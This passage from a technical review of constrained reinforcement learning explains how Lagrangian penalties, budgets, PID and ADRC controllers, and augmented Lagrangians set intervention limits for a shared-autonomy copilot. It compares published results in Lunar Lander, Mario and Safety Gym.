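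Solving directly for the best price, instead of adjusting it in small steps, would make it jump between extremes, as *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. With the policy held fixed, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$. If the copilot averages 7 interventions against a budget of 4, the Lagrangian keeps falling as $\lambda$ rises, so the minimum is at an infinite price, or at the maximum the designer permits. If it averages 2, the minimum is at zero. Adding a quadratic term makes the price respond smoothly, staying at zero while the average is within the budget and rising once it isn't. But the right price in the example is 4, and this method can hold it there only if the copilot keeps exceeding its budget.

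### Why the best policy may need a coin

In the example, the lowest upper limit and the best achievable result are both 28. When the two are equal, the problem has strong duality, or a zero duality gap. Some problems have a positive gap. Suppose that for each of the three kinds of situation, the copilot has to correct either every instance or none. With a budget of 4, it then does best by correcting only the near-crashes, which leaves it with 20 points. The dual function is unchanged, because at every price one of these all-or-nothing policies is among the best. The upper limit is therefore still 28, and no choice of price can close the gap of 8 points.

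Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes if policies may randomise, rewards and costs are bounded, and some policy stays strictly below the limit. A policy that never intervenes meets the last condition for any budget above zero.

The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The expected reward and the expected number of interventions are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, some third policy has frequencies that are an average of theirs, in any proportion. One policy in the example makes 2 interventions for 20 points and another makes 7 for 40. Mixing them in proportions of three fifths and two fifths gives

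$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 7 = 4 \text{ interventions}, \qquad 0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 40 = 28 \text{ points}.$$

Because such mixtures of policies always exist, the graph of the best return against the budget never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. Paternain and colleagues show that this property, together with the existence of a policy that stays strictly under the budget, is enough for a zero duality gap.

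The copilot can mix policies by tossing a coin at each drift, weighted to come up "correct" two fifths of the time, or by tossing it once at the start and using the same policy for the whole episode. Both methods average four interventions and 28 points. The copilot makes all seven interventions in about 1 per cent of episodes if it tosses at each drift, and in 40 per cent if it tosses once at the start. Pilots would probably notice the difference, but neither the budget nor the price takes it into account.

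Finding the right penalty doesn't produce either mixture, though. At a penalty of 4, correcting a drift gains exactly as much as it loses, so the copilot gets the same return however many drifts it corrects. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) remarks that zero duality gap seems to make a constrained problem no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the search for the multiplier. In the example, finding the multiplier still leaves the copilot free to make anywhere from 2 to 7 interventions. A Q-learning copilot would pick whichever action its critic rated slightly higher, so tiny errors in those ratings would determine its choice. A copilot could also avoid relying on chance by counting the drifts, correcting the first two in each episode and ignoring the other three, but a penalty gives it no reason to do that either.

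A neural network can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total error of $\epsilon$, the resulting frequencies differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.99, an error of 0.001 can therefore grow to 0.1. They conclude that a network that can represent policies closely enough loses almost nothing, but training may still fail to find the best policy it can represent.

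The guarantee also assumes that the environment's probabilities are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies agents that must perform well under the worst of several possible sets of probabilities. It gives an example with a positive duality gap that disappears when only one set is possible. A copilot's environment includes the human pilot, so a designer who wants one copilot to stay within its budget for every pilot in a varied group may face a problem that no single penalty per intervention can solve.

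### The case for budgets and the case for penalties

If a fixed penalty and a budget lead to the same trade-offs, the choice between them is mostly about convenience. Paternain and colleagues favour budgets because it is hard to predict what behaviour a given penalty will produce.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue more broadly that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason is that there may be no penalty that works. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$. Replacing the limit with a penalty of $c \sin x$ gives $x = \pi/2$ when $c$ is below 1, which breaks the limit, and $x = 0$ when $c$ is above 1, which is needlessly strict.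 This resembles the jump from 7 interventions to 2, except that a copilot can randomise between two policies, while this problem requires a single value of $x$.

Their second argument is that penalties take more work to tune. In one experiment, they wanted a neural network to use only half of its connections. Finding a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs, where a constrained method needs one. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one class. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 hit the target. The classifier trained with a multiplier was 84 per cent accurate, while the one trained with the penalty that came closest to the target was 74 per cent accurate. They acknowledge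 that a finer search might have found a good penalty. Updating the multiplier added less than 2 per cent to the training time in the first experiment and about 5 per cent in the second.

They also worry about accountability. Anyone can check whether a copilot averages no more than four interventions, and raising that limit to six is plainly a change of policy. Lowering a penalty from 5 to 3 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

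The counterargument is that penalties are simpler, because training doesn't also have to adjust a multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues accept that moderate tuning of penalties often gives adequate results, that multipliers can make training oscillate, and that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on other data. They recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements.

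Their own experiments do not involve reinforcement learning, where changing the policy also changes the data. The evidence there is less favourable. *SHAPO* (2026) notes that the balance between safety and performance in Lagrangian methods depends on settings such as the multiplier's starting value. In principle, training should correct a bad starting value, but it may end before that happens. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) describes a compromise for robot navigation. The multiplier stays fixed during training, which saves computation and encourages exploration, and is adjusted only when the robot is in use.

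Whether an intervention limit is a preference or a requirement depends on the user. A penalty is good enough for a user who finds overrides mildly annoying, but if the user asks for overrides on "at most one step in ten", a penalty that ignores that number is a poor way to meet the requirement.

### A copilot that adjusts its own penalty

Tan and colleagues tried both approaches. Their penalty-adapting method lets the user choose a maximum intervention rate $c'$ and updates the multiplier at every time step:

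$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \alpha\,(c' - I_t),$$

where $I_t$ here is 1 if the copilot overrides the pilot at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. With a limit of 0.1, each override raises the penalty by $0.9\alpha$ and each step without one lowers it by $0.1\alpha$. The two balance when the copilot overrides one step in ten. After each step, the copilot also updates its policy, using a reward from which the current penalty has been subtracted for any override.

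Unlike in the textbook method, the multiplier here responds to single steps instead of averages over episodes, and it changes before the policy has adapted to its previous value. The duality-gap theorem also assumes that rewards and costs are discounted equally, so it doesn't strictly cover a copilot that learns from discounted rewards under an undiscounted cost limit.

They compared the method with a fixed penalty, with their hard budget, and with the tolerance rule of Reddy and colleagues. In Lunar Lander, they used four simulated pilots. One did nothing. The laggy pilot was an expert program that repeated its last action 80 per cent of the time, and the noisy pilot was the same expert acting at random 25 per cent of the time. The sensor pilot only fired the side engines toward the landing site. In the first level of Super Mario Bros., where the player has 12 possible actions and must reach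 a flag, they used a noisy pilot.

| Method | What the designer sets | Values tried in Lunar Lander | Values tried in Mario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance rule | tolerance, 0 to 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Hard budget | overrides per episode | 16 | 9 |
| Fixed penalty | penalty per override | 13 | 8 |
| Adaptive penalty | maximum rate, 0 to 1 | 11 | 6 |

For each pilot and each value, Tan and colleagues trained ten copilots from different random seeds and tested each over 100 episodes. That comes to 2,040 copilots for Lunar Lander and 290 for Mario. They plotted average return against the intervention rate the copilots actually reached.

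The fixed penalty reached the highest returns with the fewest overrides and beat the tolerance rule in almost every comparison. In Mario it came close to the best possible return while overriding the pilot on only 21 per cent of steps. The hard budget failed with the laggy pilot but otherwise did about as well as the tolerance rule.

The adaptive penalty gave high returns and high intervention rates at nearly every setting. Even with intervention limits of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the pilot and copilot together scored far better than the pilot alone. At a limit of 0, the copilot must have exceeded the limit, because a copilot that never overrides the pilot can't improve the score. Tan and colleagues concede that the method doesn't suit users who want very few interventions. They rate it as comparable overall to the tolerance rule, with the advantage that the user sets an understandable number.

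In a small grid world where reaching the goal earns 10 points and entering the water loses 10, the fixed penalty worked as the threshold rule predicts. At a penalty of 3, the copilot stepped in only where the simulated human was about to walk into the water. As the penalty fell toward 0, it also began to correct detours. In Lunar Lander, with the sensor pilot and a penalty of 2, overrides were more common when the craft was tilted or falling fast. With both the fixed and the adaptive penalty, most overrides happened to the left and right of the landing pad, where the sensor pilot was firing an engine. The copilot mostly left the craft alone above the pad, except near the ground, where the craft needed balancing. The tolerance rule added overrides above the pad that seem to have served no purpose. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sensor pilot and continuous engine controls,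 using a different learning algorithm, and again found that more overrides brought higher returns, with the hard budget slightly behind.

It isn't surprising that a fixed penalty matched or beat an adaptive one on this kind of plot. An adaptive copilot whose penalty settles at 2 ends up solving the same problem as one trained with a penalty of 2 from the start, but its reward function changes while it learns. The fixed penalty's advantage also depends on having trained copilots at 13 different penalties. A designer who wanted a rate of 0.1 and could do only one training run would have to guess the penalty.

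### Why the low limits had so little effect

Tan and colleagues say that intervention rates are high because the constraint encourages the copilot to intervene when its rate is below the limit, and because the copilot will always intervene when the benefit exceeds the penalty.

The first explanation doesn't follow from the mathematics if the multiplier stays at or above zero. In that case, the penalty falls while the copilot is below its limit, but it can't fall past zero. The copilot gets a reward for intervening only if the multiplier becomes negative.

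The multiplier may be able to become negative in their algorithm. The stated objective requires $\lambda \ge 0$, but neither the update nor the pseudocode enforces this. Suppose the limit is 0.7 and the copilot intervenes on 20 per cent of steps. The multiplier then falls by $0.5\alpha$ per step on average, passes zero, and keeps falling until the resulting reward for intervening pushes the rate up to 0.7, so the upper limit would act as a target. At a limit of 1, which a user might choose to mean "no limit", the multiplier could never rise, and the copilot would end up overriding the pilot almost all the time. This is an inference from the printed algorithm, and the actual program may well include the missing step.

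But a negative multiplier can't explain the results at the lowest limits. At a limit of 0, every override raises the penalty and nothing lowers it. At 0.1, the penalty rises on average while the copilot intervenes on more than a tenth of steps. Random exploration should raise the penalty further, because the copilot took a random action on at least 5 per cent of training steps and, with six actions to choose from, about five in six of these would differ from the pilot's.

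The second explanation is true at any given moment but doesn't describe where training should end up. If the penalty keeps rising while the copilot is over its limit, the penalty will eventually exceed the benefit of any intervention. If a copilot still intervenes often after a million steps, its penalty hasn't risen far enough.

The most likely reason is that the multiplier moved too slowly. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the copilot intervenes on half of all steps, and the multiplier starts at zero. With a step size of $\alpha$, the multiplier reaches $400{,}000\,\alpha$ after a million steps. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, it ends training at 0.4, while Tan and colleagues tested fixed penalties as high as 50. Their list of training settings includes neither the multiplier's step size nor its starting value.

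The maps of Lunar Lander also suggest that the multiplier barely moved. They compare copilots with a penalty of 5, a budget of 50 and a rate limit of 0.7, whose intervention rates were equal to within ±0.05 according to the caption. A budget of 50 allows a rate of at most 0.5 in an episode of 100 steps and 0.17 in one of 300. The adaptive copilot could have come near its limit of 0.7 only if episodes lasted about 80 steps, or less than two seconds, so it probably stayed well below the limit. An unrestricted multiplier should have prevented this by turning negative and rewarding interventions. The rate therefore seems to have been too high under low limits and below the limit when the limit was high, as expected if the multiplier stayed nearly constant. A record of $\lambda$ during training would show whether this is right.

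Other researchers have also had trouble with Lagrangian methods at strict limits. *SafeDreamer* (2023) attributes poor results there to inaccurate critics. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP*, lowering the cost limit from the usual 25 to 0 made training unstable, and the agents could no longer earn a reasonable reward. These explanations don't fit Tan and colleagues' results very well, because their copilots had the opposite problem: they earned high rewards but exceeded the limit.

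### Whether every override should cost the same

In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) object to penalizing all interventions equally. They argue that intervening isn't bad in itself and that a copilot should be penalized only for unnecessary interventions. They also point out that Tan and colleagues need access to the pilot's policy during training.

McMahan and colleagues use neither a penalty nor a budget. They first train an expert that can see the goal, then use its critic to compare the human's action with the copilot's for every goal the human might have. The copilot intervenes only if its action is better for all of them. In Lunar Lander, steering left is correct for some landing sites and wrong for others, so the copilot leaves that to the pilot. It can intervene to prevent tipping over, which is bad wherever the pilot wants to land. They report that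 the same rule, trained once, improved the performance of eight people.

The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because a uniform penalty doesn't suppress all interventions equally. With a penalty of 4 points, the copilot still makes a rescue worth 10 and holds back only when it would gain less than 4. The rule of McMahan and colleagues ignores the size of the gain, so the copilot can override the user for an improvement of a hundredth of a point if the improvement applies to every goal. A user who finds the copilot too intrusive has no parameter to adjust.

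The point about the pilot's policy is harder to answer because training sets the multiplier for the pilot who took part in it. If a weaker pilot later uses the same copilot, intervening will be worth the penalty in more situations, and the copilot can exceed its budget in every episode without the multiplier ever rising.

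## Why the multiplier oscillates and how it is steadied

When training adjusts the penalty for each intervention, the penalty often swings above and below the right value instead of settling, and the number of interventions swings with it. This has two causes. The copilot's best policy may change so abruptly at a certain penalty that no penalty produces the budgeted number of interventions. Or the copilot may learn gradually, so interventions stay over budget for a while after the penalty is high enough, and the penalty keeps rising. These causes need different remedies, and fixing one may not fix the other.

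### Abrupt changes in the best policy

In the three-situation example, the copilot has a budget of four interventions per episode and the best price is 4. With a starting price of 0 and a step size of 0.3, it first makes 27 interventions, 23 too many, so the price jumps to 6.9. The copilot then corrects only the two near-crashes, and the price falls by 0.6 at a time until it reaches 3.9, where the copilot starts correcting drift again. From then on, the same five prices repeat:

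| Price | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Points gained | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Over the cycle, the copilot averages 4 interventions and 28 points, which is the best achievable result. But none of the five policies makes four interventions. Averaging the multiplier doesn't produce such a policy either, since its average is 4.2 and the copilot makes only two interventions at that value.

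Smaller steps bring the multiplier closer to 4. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) notes that with a fixed step size, the average multiplier stays within a bounded distance of the best one but may not reach it, and that it converges only if the steps shrink over time. Even then, the copilot switches between 7 interventions and 2, so training will end on a policy that misses the budget.

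### Guarantees for the average and for the final policy

Most convergence guarantees for these methods apply only to a mixture policy, which picks at random from all the policies that training passed through (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*). To use it, the designer would have to store them all. The mixture also meets the budget only on average over the random choice, so a pilot who gets the policy from a multiplier of 3.9 loses control seven times per episode. In practice, designers keep the final policy, which the guarantees don't cover.

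Last-iterate convergence means that the final policy itself approaches the best one. A common way to achieve it is entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a bonus for making its choices more random. If the bonus has weight $\tau$, the copilot in the example corrects each drift with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 4)/\tau}} .$$

When the multiplier is 4, the copilot corrects half the drifts, and this share falls smoothly as the multiplier rises. With $\tau = 0.5$ and the same step size of 0.3, the multiplier settles at about 4.2. The copilot then corrects 39 per cent of drifts, averages four interventions and gains 27.9 points, almost the full 28.

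Too much randomness worsens the copilot's performance, though. With $\tau = 2$, the multiplier settles at about 6.5 and the copilot gains only 22.6 points. It still averages four interventions, but it ignores 15 per cent of near-crashes and uses more than one intervention per episode on wasted fuel.

Some earlier methods with guarantees for the final policy had to solve the whole learning problem again, to high accuracy, each time the multiplier changed. Many also assumed that training could start in any state, which doesn't fit Lunar Lander, where no episode begins with the craft upside down just above the ground. Lu and colleagues drop this assumption and need only one policy update per multiplier change, once the policy for the first multiplier is accurate. The number of updates grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about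 11 times as many updates. For an earlier method that also avoids the assumption, the number grows as $1/\epsilon^{10}$, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many. The proofs cover small problems with a table of states and simple policies built from fixed features, but not a copilot based on a deep neural network.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that makes use of the multiplier's oscillation. It adds the multiplier to the state, so the copilot receives the current value as an input. In *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (2024), the agents learn a good policy for each multiplier value during training. During deployment, the usual update keeps changing the multiplier, and the agents switch policies accordingly.

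In the example, this copilot would keep making 7, 2, 2, 7 and 2 interventions and stay within its budget on average. It could also adapt to a weaker pilot, because the multiplier would rise until the average returned to four. But the pilot would find the copilot intrusive in one episode and reluctant to help in the next, for no reason visible in the game.

### Gradual learning and the missing friction

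The copilot in the example immediately finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier. Real copilots change their policies gradually, which can make the multiplier oscillate even when some policy meets the budget exactly. Stooke and colleagues explain this using Platt and Barr's 1988 analysis.

Let $x$ be the parameters of the copilot's policy, $f(x)$ the negative of its expected reward, and $g(x)$ its expected number of interventions minus the budget. Training changes $x$ to lower $f + \lambda g$, while the multiplier accumulates the excess over the budget:

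$$\dot x = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\, g(x).$$

The dots denote rates of change over training, and $\alpha$ is the multiplier's learning rate. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot x + A\,\dot x + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g .$$

This has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back toward the budget, and $A\dot x$ acts as friction. Since $A$ contains only second derivatives, the friction comes entirely from curvature in the reward or the cost. Platt and Barr showed that the system settles on a policy that meets the constraint if $A$ is positive definite, so there is friction in every direction.

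The drift corrections have no curvature. Between 2 and 7 interventions per episode, each extra one adds 4 points, so both reward and cost are straight lines. If $x$ is now the number of interventions itself, then $\dot x = 4 - \lambda$ and $\dot\lambda = \alpha(x-4)$, which combine into

$$\ddot x + \alpha\,(x - 4) = 0 .$$

This equation has no damping term, so the oscillation continues forever with a period of $2\pi/\sqrt{\alpha}$. If one unit of time is one policy update and $\alpha$ is 0.01, a full cycle takes about 63 updates. If the copilot is exactly on budget when the multiplier is 3.9, which is slightly too low, the number of interventions will swing between 3 and 5.

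When reward and cost are both linear, slowing the multiplier makes the oscillation worse. At a quarter of the learning rate, both the period and the size of the swings double, because the copilot has longer to drift away from the budget before the multiplier corrects it. The usual advice that the multiplier should learn much more slowly than the policy works when there is curvature, which adds friction. With friction $a$, the equation becomes $\ddot x + a\dot x + \alpha(x-4) = 0$, and the oscillation disappears once the multiplier's learning rate $\alpha$ is at most $a^2/4$.

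### Adding friction with a controller

Stooke and colleagues supply the friction by changing how the multiplier responds. They add a term proportional to the current excess, so that the multiplier obeys $\dot\lambda = \alpha g + \beta\dot g$. In the linear example this gives

$$\ddot x + \beta\,\dot x + \alpha\,(x-4) = 0 .$$

If $\beta$ is below $2\sqrt{\alpha}$, the copilot still overshoots in both directions before settling at the budget. At $\beta = 2\sqrt{\alpha}$, called critical damping, it returns to the budget as fast as it can without oscillating. A larger $\beta$ makes the return slower. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the critical value is 0.2, and the copilot that would have swung between 3 and 5 interventions instead rises once, to 4.37, and then settles at 4.

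The complete method uses proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, a standard technique in engineering. After each batch of training data, the multiplier is

$$\lambda_k = \max\{0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \partial_k\}.$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the current cost minus the budget. The integral $I_k$ is the running sum of these differences, kept at or above zero, and $\partial_k$ is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term.

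The ordinary multiplier uses only the integral term. This term accumulates past violations, so it can hold the multiplier at 4 once the copilot is on budget and the other two terms are zero. The proportional term reacts immediately. With $K_P = 0.2$, it adds 0.6 to the multiplier when the copilot is three interventions over budget. The derivative term can raise the multiplier while the copilot is still under budget if its interventions are increasing quickly.

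None of this stops the first kind of cycle. If a copilot jumps straight to its best policy, no penalty makes four interventions better than its other options, so a controller that only adjusts the penalty can't hold it at four.

Some of the newer theory resembles control engineering. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* proposes an optimistic gradient method, which in a common version adds the change in the gradient since the last step to each update. For the multiplier, this amounts to a proportional term. The same paper and Lu and colleagues also use regularisation that pulls the multiplier toward zero. In the linear example, a pull of strength $\mu$ adds friction of $\alpha\mu$ but leaves the copilot $4\mu$ interventions over budget. With $\alpha = 0.01$, critical damping would require $\mu = 20$, which would leave the copilot 80 interventions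 over budget, so this pull is useful only in small amounts alongside other measures.

### Making the gains independent of the reward scale

If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the right price rises from 4 to 40. An adjustable multiplier can find the new price, unlike a fixed penalty, but with the same gains it behaves as if the controller were ten times weaker. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by multiplying the cost part of the policy update by

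$$\frac{\lVert \nabla J \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert},$$

the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. At a multiplier of 1, reward and cost then have equally strong effects on the policy, whatever their units. In tests with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller than usual, training proceeded almost identically.

They also divide the whole objective by $1+\lambda$. Otherwise, a large multiplier would cause large policy updates, which can destabilise learning on their own.

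### What PID control achieved

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move toward goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, costs in most environments oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly. For a four-legged robot with 12 joints, adding a proportional gain of 1 removed the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200 per episode, and rewards remained good.

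A higher integral gain also reduced the oscillations, as the linear example predicts. But at a gain of 0.1, the multiplier jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the robot earned less reward. Adding a proportional term avoided this and made the choice of integral gain matter less on all four robot tasks tested. Derivative control also prevented the first overshoot. These were the best results on the benchmark in 2020.

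Later tests of PID control have been less favourable. In an appendix to *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, PID control lowered the average cost per episode during training from 16.7 to 13.7, but raised the 99th percentile, a measure of the worst episodes, from 64 to 83.

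Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examined the multiplier more systematically. To find the best fixed value for each task, they trained agents with 25 multipliers, using ten random seeds per multiplier and 35 million steps per agent. The best value varied by task. An ordinary adjustable multiplier matched the best fixed one on two navigation tasks and beat it on two others. The improvement is surprising if training only has to find the right value, and Spoor and colleagues attribute it to the very different course that learning takes when the multiplier changes during training.

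They found that the ordinary multiplier oscillated and that PID control made it smoother but did not consistently improve results. Which method did best depended on the task, and sometimes on the cost limit within a task. They conclude that with PID control, stability depends on the choice of gains. *CSPO* (2026) makes the same point about the extra settings.

The evidence against PID control is weaker than this sounds, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains: 0.0001 for the proportional and integral terms, and zero for the derivative. When the cost is 25 units over the limit, the proportional term adds only 0.0025 to the multiplier, while useful multipliers were often around 1. Stooke and colleagues' proportional gains were at least 100 times larger, even allowing for a tenfold difference in how the two studies scaled costs. The multiplier may have been smoother only because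 Spoor and colleagues' low gains made it change slowly.

The ordinary multiplier also needs tuning. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the widely used software toolkit OmniSafe, warns that setting the multiplier's starting value or learning rate too high leads to low reward, while setting either too low leads to violated limits.

### A budget that tightens gradually

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The method treats everything that changes the cost, other than the multiplier, as one unknown disturbance. A small running calculation called an observer estimates the disturbance from recent costs so that the multiplier can cancel it.

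They also replace the budget with a schedule. At the start of training, the target equals the agent's current cost, and it then moves smoothly down to the real limit. If the cost is initially steady, the target after time $t$ is

$$r(t) = d + (C_0 - d)(1 + c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t},$$

where $C_0$ is the starting cost and $c_r$ sets the speed. For a copilot that starts at 27 interventions with a budget of 4, a speed of 0.1 gives targets of about 21 after 10 updates, 13 after 20 and 5 after 50. The price therefore doesn't leap to 6.9 in response to the first batch.

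With $e$ as the gap between cost and target, $k_p$ and $k_d$ as control gains, and $\omega$ as the speed of the observer, the resulting multiplier is

$$\lambda = (k_p + \omega k_d)\,e + (k_d + \omega)\,\dot e + \omega k_p\!\int\! e\,dt - \ddot r .$$

The derivation requires that a higher multiplier lower the cost. The paper's printed cost model has the opposite sign, but the final formula is correct. The first three terms are PID control applied to $e$. When the target is constant, the last term vanishes and the formula is ordinary PID control with gains that depend on one another. The observer therefore provides a way to choose the gains, and the target schedule extends the method beyond PID.

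Zhang and colleagues compared the three kinds of multiplier on two simulated driving tasks, using two on-policy learning algorithms (PPO and TRPO) and two off-policy ones (DDPG and TD3). The table shows the percentage of training during which the cost exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm | Pushing task: ordinary / PID / ADRC | Racing-car task: ordinary / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 / 62 / 42 | 81 / 72 / 47 |
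| TRPO | 55 / 45 / 29 | 64 / 49 / 34 |
| DDPG | 66 / 52 / 47 | 71 / 72 / 68 |
| TD3 | 81 / 70 / 41 | 75 / 73 / 71 |

ADRC did best in every row, but for off-policy algorithms on the racing-car task the improvement was no larger than the variation between runs. Even the best combination exceeded its limit for 29 per cent of training.

The paper claims that its method reduces violations by up to 74 per cent. That figure matches the result for the best of three values of $k_p$ in a separate sensitivity test with PPO, where violations fell from 79 per cent with PID to 20 per cent. With the worst value, they fell only to 70 per cent. The choice of gains evidently still matters, although one aim was to avoid this kind of tuning.

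Another test with PPO removed parts of the method. The complete version violated the limit during 33 per cent of training, compared with 65 per cent without the schedule and 79 per cent for PID. Removing the schedule therefore eliminated most of the improvement over PID. This is encouraging for copilot designers, because a schedule is simple to add to any multiplier, including the one Tan and colleagues used.

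### A penalty that grows with the excess

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty for departing from the budget to the ordinary price. In the linear example, with a penalty of $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x-4)^2$, the copilot's policy changes at the rate $\dot x = 4 - \lambda - \rho(x-4)$, and the equation of motion becomes

$$\ddot x + \rho\,\dot x + \alpha\,(x-4) = 0 .$$

This is the same equation as for proportional control, with $\rho$ in place of $\beta$. Stooke and colleagues point out that in general the quadratic penalty also introduces a second term, which may counteract the damping.

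Unlike PID control, the quadratic penalty can also handle abrupt changes in the best policy. Without this penalty, 2 and 7 interventions are equally good for the copilot when the multiplier is 4. The penalty makes an average of 4 interventions the single best choice, provided that the copilot can randomise or count.

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, combine this idea with a diffusion policy. This policy starts from a random action and refines it in several steps, so it can represent two very different good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The usual policy for continuous controls centers a single bell curve on one action, which might fall between the two.

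They guide the refinement with an augmented Lagrangian for each state and action. If $Q_c(s,a)$ is the estimated future cost of an action and $h$ is the limit, the effective price is

$$\max\{0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(Q_c(s,a) - h)\}.$$

When the ordinary Lagrangian guided the same kind of policy, the multiplier oscillated. With the augmented Lagrangian, the multiplier was steadier and the agent got within its limit sooner. The complete method met the limit on every task tested, with fewer environment steps than an on-policy algorithm. It also averages the estimates of several cost critics, so these results can't be attributed to the quadratic term alone. Adding an augmented Lagrangian to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard off-policy algorithm with a Gaussian policy, produced no consistent improvement.

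A quadratic penalty on the average excess leaves the best policy unchanged, because the excess is zero when the budget is exactly used. Cheng and colleagues state that their quadratic term has this property, but their formula applies it to individual actions. It adds $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(Q_c(s,a)-h)^2$ whenever the effective multiplier is positive, and this is zero only for actions whose expected cost is exactly at the limit.

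The difference would matter in the earlier example with an average budget of 4, where half the episodes need no interventions and half need eight. With $\lambda = 4$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the effective penalty per intervention is 2 in the quiet episodes and 6 in the dangerous ones, so it most strongly discourages interventions for the pilots who need them most.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds on augmented Lagrangians. It reports that oscillation, a known problem with a single multiplier, gets worse when a network produces a different multiplier for every state.

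### Old and inaccurate estimates of the cost

The multiplier responds to cost estimates, so errors in those estimates lead to errors in the multiplier. Off-policy algorithms need less data because they reuse old experience, but this makes costs harder to estimate accurately, since much of that experience comes from earlier policies that intervened more or less often than the current one. Cheng and colleagues argue that inaccurate cost critics move the multiplier in the wrong direction, especially early in training, and that the resulting change in the policy introduces new errors into the estimates.

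In the linear example, updating the multiplier using the number of interventions from several updates ago can make its swings grow over time. With the integral term alone, any delay has this effect. With the critically damped settings, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the swings grow only once the delay exceeds about six updates.

Stored penalties cause another delay. If the learner saves each reward with the penalty already subtracted, and the multiplier has risen steadily from 0 to 4, the average penalty in its memory is only 2. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by training separate critics for reward and cost and combining them using the current multiplier. A copilot trained with Q-learning could similarly store the task reward and the intervention separately and apply the current multiplier when it learns from them.

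### Too few human interventions to measure a rate

Stooke and colleagues recalculated their multiplier after each batch of 13,312 simulation steps, about 13 episodes' worth, collected from 104 copies of the environment running at once. They smoothed the proportional term over roughly the last 20 updates and trained for 40 million steps in total. At Lunar Lander's 50 steps per second, one batch would take a human pilot four and a half minutes, and the whole run would take 222 hours.

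Human interventions also arrive in clusters, since one decision to take over can cover many steps. If takeovers occur independently, a count of $n$ has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the estimated rate has an error of about 30 per cent after ten takeovers and 10 per cent after 100. Hoque and colleagues' ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 takeovers per successful episode on the ring task, so collecting 100 takeovers for a single adjustment of the multiplier would take more than 110 such episodes.

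The proportional term is very sensitive to such noise. With a budget of four takeovers and one episode per update, the count will typically be off by two in either direction, so a gain of 1 would move the multiplier by 2 at random. Smoothing reduces the noise but adds delay, which removes some of the damping the term is meant to provide. The derivative term is even more sensitive, because it responds to the difference between two noisy counts.

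Zhang and colleagues' rule for setting the speed of their observer divides by the change in cost from one update to the next. This is a problem when each batch has only a few takeovers, because the change will then often be exactly zero.

These difficulties haven't shown up in the experiments because the experiments didn't involve people. Stooke, Sootla, Spoor, Zhang, Cheng and their colleagues tested their multipliers on costs from simulated robots, mostly for touching hazards or moving too fast. Peng and colleagues came closest to testing human overrides, using a PID-controlled multiplier to limit how often a trained program took over from their driving agent. A simulated hazard has the same effect throughout training, but a tired or trusting instructor takes over less often, and the multiplier then falls even if the agent drives no better.

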